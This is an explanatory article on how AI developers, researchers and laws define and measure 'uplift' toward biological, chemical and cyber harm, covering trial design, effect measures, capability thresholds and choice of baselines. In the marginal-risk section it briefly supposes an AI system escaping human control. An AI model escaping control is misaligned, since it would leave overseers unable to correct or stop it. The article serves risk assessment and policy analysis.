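# AI uplift claims: what uplift studies measure and how to check them

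## What an uplift claim says

In AI safety, uplift is the change an AI system causes in what people achieve at a task, compared with what they would achieve without it. Developers and governments mostly use the word when discussing harm, such as how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. From 2023 on, leading AI companies published safety policies that tie stronger safeguards to what a model could help people do, so they need to estimate that help. The estimates appear in system cards, which are documents that report a developer's safety tests of one model.

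One uplift claim, "~2× uplift", appears in the system card that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours, over three days, to write detailed reports on novel biological workflows. Some could use Claude, while the control group had only the internet. Expert graders scored the reports, and the group with Claude scored roughly twice as high.

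### The five parts of a claim

A reader can't tell from "2× uplift" alone what doubled or for whom. A complete claim has five parts: who gets the help, with what task, from which model in what condition, compared with what, and how large the uplift is.

The participants in the Opus 4.6 trial were trained molecular biologists, so the result is weak evidence about people who have never worked in a laboratory. The labels given to participants can also mislead. In its June 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a trial with ten PhD chemists and calls those without the model a "non-expert" control group. Both descriptions can be right, since a chemist may know nothing about weapons, but a reader who sees only "non-expert" won't know that the group had chemistry PhDs.

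The task was to write a report, and nobody carried anything out. The report had to contain new ideas. Working out how to repeat a published procedure is a different task, and a model may help a lot with one but hardly at all with the other.

The participants used Claude Opus 4.6 on the Claude.ai website, with web search and a setting that lets the model reason at length before answering. "Condition" covers both tools like these and safeguards. In its April 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave people a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. This version also came from an earlier point in training than the released model. Such a trial helps show what the model could do for someone who stole it or got past its protections, who would get more help than an ordinary customer.

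The comparison was with people who had the internet. That baseline is ambiguous because the internet of 2026 is full of AI. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with 2023 tools.

"Twice" here refers to the graders' score, not to the number of people who succeeded. The graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so if Anthropic had counted plans likely to work instead of adding up points, it would have had no doubling to report.

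Many published claims omit one or more of the parts. The chemistry trial in the Mythos 5 card compared seven chemists who had the model with three who did not, and Anthropic reports "significant uplift" without a figure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives even less detail, stating that Claude Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The company explains this as capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else, but does not specify how much biology the actor already knows. This test also differs from the one in the Opus 4.6 trial, because a person can do twice as well with help that was available elsewhere but would have taken weeks to find.

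Some uplift claims don't come from a trial. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports "uplift" scores that experts gave after working with the model, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. There was no control group. Each expert compared the model's help with what they believed a person could get without it, so the scores are informed opinions about a difference that a trial would measure.

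### Comparing groups, because nobody can compare one person

Let Y(1) be the score a person would get on a task with the AI system, and Y(0) the score the same person would get on the same task without it. The uplift for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The difficulty a trial has to solve is that nobody ever sees both scores. If someone writes a report with Claude, the score they would have got without Claude is a counterfactual, and we can't observe it. Statisticians call this setup the potential outcomes framework, and it underlies the trials that Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed with 16 researchers who run uplift studies.

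Having each person do the task twice, once with AI and once without, can distort the measured uplift because the first attempt affects the second. Someone who has already written the report once knows more the second time and would do better with or without help. Putting the AI attempt first does not fix this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had one. A researcher who tested everyone with AI first and without it second would mistake that decline for uplift.

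So researchers compare groups, and how they should interpret the difference depends on how people ended up in each group. Suppose volunteers choose for themselves whether to use AI, and those who use it average 60 points while the rest average 40. The gap is 20 points, but perhaps the keener and better-read people chose AI and would have averaged 55 without it. In that case, AI added 5 points and the other 15 were there from the start. Researchers can't separate these two parts using the averages alone.

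In a randomized controlled trial, people are assigned at random to work with or without the AI system. Skill, motivation and experience therefore don't influence who gets it, and on average the two groups would have scored the same without it. Researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the AI, after allowing for chance differences between the groups. With ten people in each group, those differences can still be large, since the three best biologists may all land in one group. Anthropic writes only that the twenty participants in the Opus 4.6 trial were "split", which doesn't establish whether they were assigned at random.

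Even a well-run trial yields an average. An average gain of ten points could mean that everyone gained ten points, or that one person in ten gained a hundred and the rest gained nothing. The difference may matter little to an employer, but it matters to someone worried about a single dangerous person.

The control group must also work under the same conditions as the group with AI. In two Anthropic trials, PhD-level participants wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders scored it. Participants had two days in the Claude Opus 4 trial and four in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, where the internet-only control group also did better. The Opus 4.5 system card therefore compares each model's users with the control group from their own trial, which gives 1.82× for Opus 4 and 1.97× for Opus 4.5. The average scores with the models were 0.498 and 0.668, so the control groups must have averaged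 about 0.27 and 0.34. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the older control group's would have given about 2.4×, and Anthropic had decided in advance to treat anything above 2× as an important signal.

### Ratios, differences and odds

There are several ways to measure the difference between two groups. When each person either succeeds or fails at a task, the standard measures come from medicine. In medicine, "risk" means the share of people to whom something happens, so here it means the share who succeed.

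The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. The odds ratio works with odds, meaning successes divided by failures (a 20% success rate is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25), and divides the odds with AI by the odds without it. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without:

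- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- risk difference = p₁ − p₀
- odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The three can give very different impressions of the same result.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.4 points | 5.02 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 40 points | 9 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 | 80 points | infinite |
| 90% | 99% | 1.1 | 9 points | 11 |

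A "fivefold uplift" can mean that the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 20% to 100%. Among a thousand people who try, the first adds four successes and the second adds eight hundred. Even four would be too many if the result were catastrophic, but readers can't judge how much an uplift matters without the starting rate, which headlines often omit.

Odds ratios appear because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. They nearly equal the risk ratio when success is rare but are much larger when it is common. A reader who takes "an odds ratio of 9" to mean "nine times as likely" will overstate the effect in the 10%-to-50% case, where success is five times as likely.

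Because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1/p₀. If half the control group succeeds, for example, even the best model can only double the success rate. Ho and Berg (2025) raise this problem with the system card for Claude Opus 4 in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as the mark of significant additional risk in a weapons-planning trial, but the internet-only baseline was 25%, so reaching that mark would take a score of 125%. They note that this could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of scores. A fixed ratio also becomes harder to reach as people without AI get better at the task, which is an odd property for a warning threshold.

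Anthropic's "~2×" for Opus 4.6 compares graders' scores, not success rates, so it is none of these three measures. Scores use more of the information in a small trial, but they are a poor guide to success. Anthropic says of the virus protocols in the Opus 4.5 trial that a single critical failure would probably make the whole protocol useless. A group's score could rise from 0.34 to 0.67 and the group could still have almost no chance of producing a protocol that works.

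### The model alone, people alone, and people with the model

Uplift is the difference between how well people do with the model and how well they do without it. Discussions of uplift conflate these two quantities with a third, how well the model does on its own, which is not part of the calculation.

The Mythos Preview system card reports all three for another trial, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a virology protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, so a lower number is better. Five runs in which the model worked by itself averaged 4.0 critical failures, and twelve biologists who used the model averaged 4.3. Six biologists with only the internet produced significantly worse protocols, but their average appears only in a chart. The two averages given in the text are therefore for the model alone and for people with the model, and the 0.3 difference between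 them is not uplift. If anything, adding the biologists made the results slightly worse, though with groups this small there may well be no real difference.

If the model does as well by itself as people do with its help, a person who handed over the task might get as much from it as one who worked with it for 16 hours. A trial measures what its participants got from the model, which can be less than the model is capable of.

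More often, the worry is that a model is less useful to real people than its test scores suggest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, starts from this concern. Models were improving on biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to the model itself, but it was unclear whether novices did better with them than with the internet alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also argues for testing with people and for comparing the model with the most easily accessible alternative.

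A capable model can fail to produce uplift for different reasons. A laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures, showed no sign of uplift, but the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for AI to improve on their results. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the transcripts of that trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given incorrect advice.

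The word "uplift" implies improvement, but a treatment's effect can also be negative or zero, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for the same reason, but keep it because it is widely used. In the measures above, a risk ratio of 1 or a risk difference of 0 means no effect, and lower values mean a loss. The sign of the effect can also depend on when researchers measure it. The people Liu and colleagues tested did better while they had the assistant and worse once they no longer had it.

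## How developers and laws define uplift

When a developer says whether a model gives "significant uplift", it is usually comparing the model with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Companies define their thresholds differently and revise them often, so the same trial result can meet one company's threshold but not another's. To judge the claim, a reader needs the definition that applied when the company made it.

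### One word, several quantities

Organizations use the word "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares how four of them use it. RAND, an American research organization, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI, so a student writing a better essay with AI would count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses "uplift studies" for research on how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely used the word in the 2024 document that the paper cites, where it meant one model version's improvement over another, with no human in the comparison. Anthropic mostly uses it to mean help with weapons, but the paper finds no definition that specifies how to measure it.

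Anthropic also uses "uplift" in two senses other than the ratio of scores in its trials. In its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers people who misused Claude, uplift is how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This has to be estimated because there is no control group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses "productivity uplift" for how much technical staff thought Claude Opus 4.6 added to their own work. The 16 staff surveyed gave guesses from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. A 100% uplift in that survey means a doubling, which Anthropic would write as 2× in a trial.

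### The thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The threshold doesn't specify a baseline for comparison or quantify "significantly". The February *Risk Report* is a little more specific. It describes the danger as help that goes well beyond what is available on the public internet and could raise novices to the level of experts.

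CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic takes this to mean that, with the model, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing an agent to deploying it, which would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic says that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, that the specialists number in the hundreds or so, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

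The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for known biological and chemical threats. A model reaches it by giving novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create such a threat. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. The second case is not uplift in the usual sense, because the model is not helping a person.

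The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines the level "CBRN uplift 1" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 separates uplift from enabling. A model is "high" risk if it gives significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario but doesn't enable anyone to carry it out. A model is "critical" risk if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

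| Threshold and version | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Nothing named in the threshold | "Significantly help" with known weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2, July 2026 | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables a known threat |
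| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | An expert, or nobody | Nothing named in the threshold | Enables a dangerous new threat, or does the work itself |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Nothing named in the threshold | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta high, February 2025 | Depends on the scenario | Nothing named in the threshold | Significant uplift that stops short of enabling the scenario |
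| Meta critical, February 2025 | Depends on the scenario | Any route without the model | The model alone makes the scenario possible |

The comparison column matters most when several companies have similar models. A new model's help counts in full when the comparison is with the tools of 2021 or the models of 2023, even if every rival offers the same help. The same help may not count under a test of "uniquely enable", because an attacker could get it from a rival. Two developers could therefore publish opposite conclusions about equally capable models and both be correct under their own tests. If a threshold names no comparison, readers can't tell whether the people without the model are supposed to have other AI. *Principles and Guidelines* finds this ambiguity in many capability thresholds.

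These definitions of uplift don't fit hacking well. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. OpenAI's framework has one, based on how much of an attack the model can automate, which a trial comparing people with and without the model would not measure directly.

### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for the most serious weapons twice since introducing it. According to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it changed the threshold to cover models able to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic adopted the current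 wording, about substituting for scarce expertise, on May 26, 2026.

The May revision lowered the threshold for harm from damage far beyond COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. It also raised the amount of help a model must provide, and this second change has drawn more attention because it alters what the model is compared with. Let p₀ be a team's chance of success without the model, p_M its chance with the model, and p_S its chance with a recruited specialist and no model. The February wording required p_M to be significantly higher than p₀, while the May wording roughly requires p_M to be as high as p_S.

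Suppose a team's chance of success is 2% without help (p₀), 10% with the model (p_M) and 40% with a specialist (p_S). The model makes success five times as likely, which most people would call significant help. It still falls below the new threshold because it adds 8 percentage points, compared with the specialist's 38, and so doesn't replace the specialist.

The 0-to-4 scale on which experts rated Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same gap between helping an expert and substituting for one. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it matches a world-leading expert. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any model a 4. It says the weaknesses that keep the model below CB-2 include poor strategic judgment and a tendency to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. A team that needs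 an expert to catch those mistakes still has to find one, however much time the model saves.

The new wording also does not cover speeding up people who already have the expertise. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to actors who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but says it is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who could.

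By August, the difference between the two wordings mattered in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in that month's risk report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. Anthropic placed its models below the threshold in both reports, but the findings aren't equivalent, because it had released stronger models and changed the test in between.

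Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the threat it is concerned about more closely. It calls the new text a clarification of what it had always meant, and adds that its past arguments for why a model did not cross the old threshold would also work for the new one. This claim has some support. Before the revision, Anthropic had already placed Claude Mythos Preview below CB-2 because of its limits in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and sorting good hypotheses from bad, which are the abilities one would hire a top specialist for. A model that can't significantly help a team presumably can't replace its specialist either. But a model that can't replace the specialist may well help the team significantly, and such a model would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

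In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz finds substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. More broadly, he expects that if a leading lab's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks the bar for such changes should be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross. He also expects labs to act on an obvious danger even when a model is technically below the threshold. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 fits that last expectation. The company placed the model below CB-2 but still restricted access to its dual-use biology abilities, meaning those that serve both medicine and weapons. Readers therefore can't infer which safeguards a model has from its placement below CB-2.

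### The fivefold threshold

Anthropic once set numerical thresholds for the help it considered dangerous, such as a fivefold uplift in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4. It stated the baseline score of 25%, but Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, object that it published neither the rubric behind that score nor its reasoning for the thresholds. Without the rubric, outsiders can't tell what a person who scores 25% can do, or what a fivefold increase would mean. Ho and Berg accept that a detailed rubric might help an attacker, but see little danger in publishing the range of scores.

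The February *Risk Report* gives a different figure for the same trial, listing 2.8× as the threshold for ASL-3, Anthropic's name for the stronger set of safeguards. Against the same baseline, 2.8× is a score of 70%, which people can reach. Participants with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or about 2.5×, which is below both figures. But Anthropic reports that average with a margin of 13 points either way, a range that includes 70%.

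Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 even though the model did not reach the numerical threshold, saying it could not clearly rule out the need for them. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified. The episode suggests that a numerical threshold may have little effect on such decisions in practice. Anthropic's current policy doesn't bind the company to such a number. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety. This lets the company replace tests that are no longer informative, but it leaves outsiders without a fixed result to check. Anthropic also concedes that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly.

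### What the laws say

The company policies came first, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. However, the legal texts use different words from the policies.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, refers to "expert-level assistance" rather than relying on the term "uplift". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is an incident in which the model provides such assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than this type of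 AI model. This exclusion resembles a no-AI baseline, because a developer may be excused if the information is in a textbook, but not merely because a rival chatbot also provides it. However, the exclusion compares only the information itself and doesn't account for the time a model saves by finding and assembling it.

By contrast, a cyberattack counts under the law only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so that clause doesn't cover a model that only makes a human hacker more effective.

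The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. It describes the risk of cyberattacks in similar terms. This is closer to the ordinary sense of uplift than SB 53 is. It covers both enabling more people to do harm and enabling people who were already capable of harm to do more, two effects that company thresholds often don't distinguish.

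Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than a pandemic like COVID-19, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk under California law and still be far from CB-2. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, not SB 53's, and it handles legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Readers who find the phrase in a company document may need to check which meaning applies.

### What result would show a crossing

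A randomized trial could come close to testing CB-1 if people with science degrees worked on a harmless task that demands the same skills as building a weapon. But the policy doesn't say how large a difference between the groups would be significant, and experts could dispute whether success at the harmless task carries over. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it "conservatively" treats its strongest models as if they do. A statement that a model "has CB-1 capabilities" therefore means that Anthropic hasn't ruled them out, not that it has measured uplift.

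Testing whether a model has crossed CB-2 would take an unusual trial with three kinds of team: some working alone, some with the model and some with a world-leading specialist. If teams with the model did about as well as teams with the specialist, that would show the model had crossed the threshold. But showing that two groups are equal takes many more participants than showing a large difference between them, and there are only hundreds of such specialists to recruit from. The task also couldn't be run safely from end to end.

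Anthropic ran a related test on a harmless problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. All five teams had the model, and two of them included specialists in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. This is some evidence about whether a specialist still adds much once everyone has the model. But with only five teams, and specialists who were not necessarily world-leading, the test can't establish that the model replaces a world-leading specialist. The CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 therefore rests mainly on the judgment of experts who worked with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the verdict but says there may have been fewer than ten of these experts.

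It is easier to show that a model is below such a threshold than above it. For one virology trial, Anthropic decided that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures per protocol would rule out the concern, and participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 5.6. This test needs no control group, because if people with the model still produce protocols that would fail, the model hasn't replaced the missing expertise. But a protocol with no visible failures might still not work in a laboratory, so a low failure count wouldn't show that the model had replaced that expertise.

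OpenAI's High threshold is easier to test in a trial than most because it specifies who gets help (novices), the comparison (the tools of 2021) and the outcome (whether they can create the threat). A laboratory trial could use a harmless substitute and measure how many novices succeed. Limiting a control group to the tools of 2021 would be hard, though, because today's search engines answer with AI. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that works through connected equipment. Researchers could test that part without a human trial by letting the model run a harmless version of the process.

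Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, which is roughly the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage from a success. A trial can help estimate only the chance of success. Doubling that chance would double expected harm only if the other two factors stayed the same, and estimates of those factors have to come from other evidence.

A study would support a claim that a model meets Meta's "uniquely enable" standard if some people succeeded with the model and nobody succeeded without it, even with access to everything else, including rival models. A single success in the control group would refute the claim. Even if none of 30 people in the control group succeeded, the true success rate without the model could still be almost 10%, so the claim would remain unproven.

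Under SB 53, the first question is whether the model's help is expert-level, which specialists can judge from its answers without a trial. They would then have to search public sources for the same information. Testing the EU code's "barriers to entry" requires a trial with participants at several levels of training, to see whether novices with the model succeed as often as trained people without it.

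## Choosing the comparison: what "without AI" means

People in a control group always have some technology, so an uplift figure depends on which tools the researchers allowed them. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described some control groups limited to basic web search or to non-AI tools, and others that had human experts or different software. One expert gave the example of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot appeared, so a trial of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete.

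### One success rate, several uplifts

Suppose that 24% of novices succeed at a task when they have a new model and the internet. The researchers also run four comparison groups, with these invented results:

| Comparison group | Success rate | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 2% | 12 | 22 points | What do the internet and the model add together? |
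| Internet with all AI blocked | 10% | 2.4 | 14 points | What does AI add in total? |
| Internet as people now find it, with AI answers in search | 16% | 1.5 | 8 points | What does the model add for someone who only searches the web? |
| Internet and an older or freely downloadable model | 20% | 1.2 | 4 points | What does this release add to the AI people already have? |

A developer could truthfully report any of these ratios for the same model.

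The 12-fold figure is the most misleading. The people with the model also had the internet, so the figure includes the help they got from websites and videos, which can be substantial. In Active Site's laboratory trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*), participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A group without internet is a fair control only if the people with the model are offline too.

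Blocking all AI comes closest to the 2021 tools that OpenAI's threshold specifies. Many definitions of uplift are vaguer. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), quotes one that compares AI with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Search now includes AI answers, and in the invented example, adding those answers alone cuts the uplift from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

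It also matters whether the older model is downloadable. Nobody can recall a model that people have already copied, so an attacker can count on having it, whereas a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

Comparing the model with a human adviser tests whether it could replace an expert, which is roughly the criterion for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. If 30% of novices succeeded with an adviser and the internet, the risk ratio for the model would be 0.8 (24% divided by 30%), even though the model raises the success rate of people without an adviser from 10% to 24%.

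### Marginal risk

The argument over which comparison to use came largely from a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. By early 2024, researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, replied that the same information was on the internet. They argued that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to society compared with existing technology, closed models or some other stated reference point.

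Marginal risk is broader than uplift because it also depends on how well society can defend itself. Kapoor and colleagues propose working it out in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond this.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
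6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk.

In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first risk was low because attackers already had such software and defenders could use AI too. Photoshop had long made fake sexual images possible, but open models let people without any skill make them, and users could easily remove the safeguards. Both judgments describe the models of early 2024, and the first in particular may not hold for current ones.

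Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't settle whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models.

European transport regulation uses similar reasoning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites its principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk doesn't grow if the new train is no more dangerous. A new AI model that meets the same standard can still increase the total risk, because it is usually added to the models already available.

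### The boiling frog

Suppose a developer treats an uplift of 1.5-fold or more as a warning sign and compares each new model with the previous one. Without AI, 10% of people succeed at the task. Each release multiplies the success rate by 1.2, so it rises to 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% and 24.9%. After five releases, people are about 2.5 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI, but no release has reached the 1.5-fold threshold because each was compared only with the one before it.

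One expert RAND interviewed calls this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same danger and names the two baselines behind it. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper gives 2023 technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline, which uses the term loosely because GPT-4 came out that March. The paper also finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

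The argument for updating the baseline is that it fits the decision a developer has to make. If attackers can already download a model that gets them to 20%, withholding one that would get them to 24% can prevent a rise of at most 4 percentage points, however large the total effect of AI has become. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that a fixed historical standard could handicap careful developers while others release models with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in threats that are unrelated to AI.

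This reasoning assumes that a second dangerous model merely substitutes for the first. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions for this to be true of misuse: attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The authors doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

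For some other dangers, each model adds its own risk even if similar models already exist. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a virus laboratory with poor security that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and that defends itself by saying other laboratories are just as careless. This defense fails even if only marginal risk counts, because the laboratory still adds about 1% a month whatever the others do. An AI system that might escape human control is more like that laboratory than like a second copy of a textbook, which adds no new information.

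Marginal reasoning is harder to defend when everyone's marginal contribution really is zero. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine can correctly argue that the worker would have become ill without working there. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway. Five AI companies could make the same argument about an attacker who had access to all their models.

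As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. If companies compare themselves with the least careful developer, that developer can set the standard for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also warns that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models but objects to relying on them alone, especially for open releases, which nobody can reverse.

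Both comparisons are legitimate, since an AI-free control group measures the total effect of AI and a control group using the previous model measures what a single release adds. But if a developer can publish only one, the AI-free comparison is more useful to outsiders. A reader can estimate roughly what a second model added to the first by comparing two trials that use the same task and the same kind of AI-free control group. A single comparison between successive models isn't enough to work out the total effect.

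The AI-free comparison also needs fewer participants. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 110 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 24%, but about 1,700 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 24%. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had more than 1,000 participants in all. A typical trial with an updated control group would therefore probably miss the 4-point rise, and a developer could mistake the null result for evidence that the new model adds nothing.

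### Contamination and spillover

Researchers use the term "contamination" for control participants using AI against the rules. One of RAND's interviewees expects more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials, because control participants can easily use AI on a phone but usually can't get hold of a trial drug. The risk is greater when the control group is allowed online. Spillover is less direct, as when a participant with the model tells a friend in the control group which approach worked. It is most likely among people who see each other daily, such as classmates or colleagues.

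Realistic trials make both problems worse. A study that lasts weeks is closer to real work than one that lasts an afternoon, but it gives people more chances to talk and to cheat. Paying participants for good results encourages them to try as hard as a determined attacker would, but it gives the control group a reason to break the rules.

In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues took several steps to keep the control group from getting help from AI. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions on laptops and phones that the study provided. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked the control group from every AI tool that the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and they had no email or messaging. The two groups worked in separate spaces.

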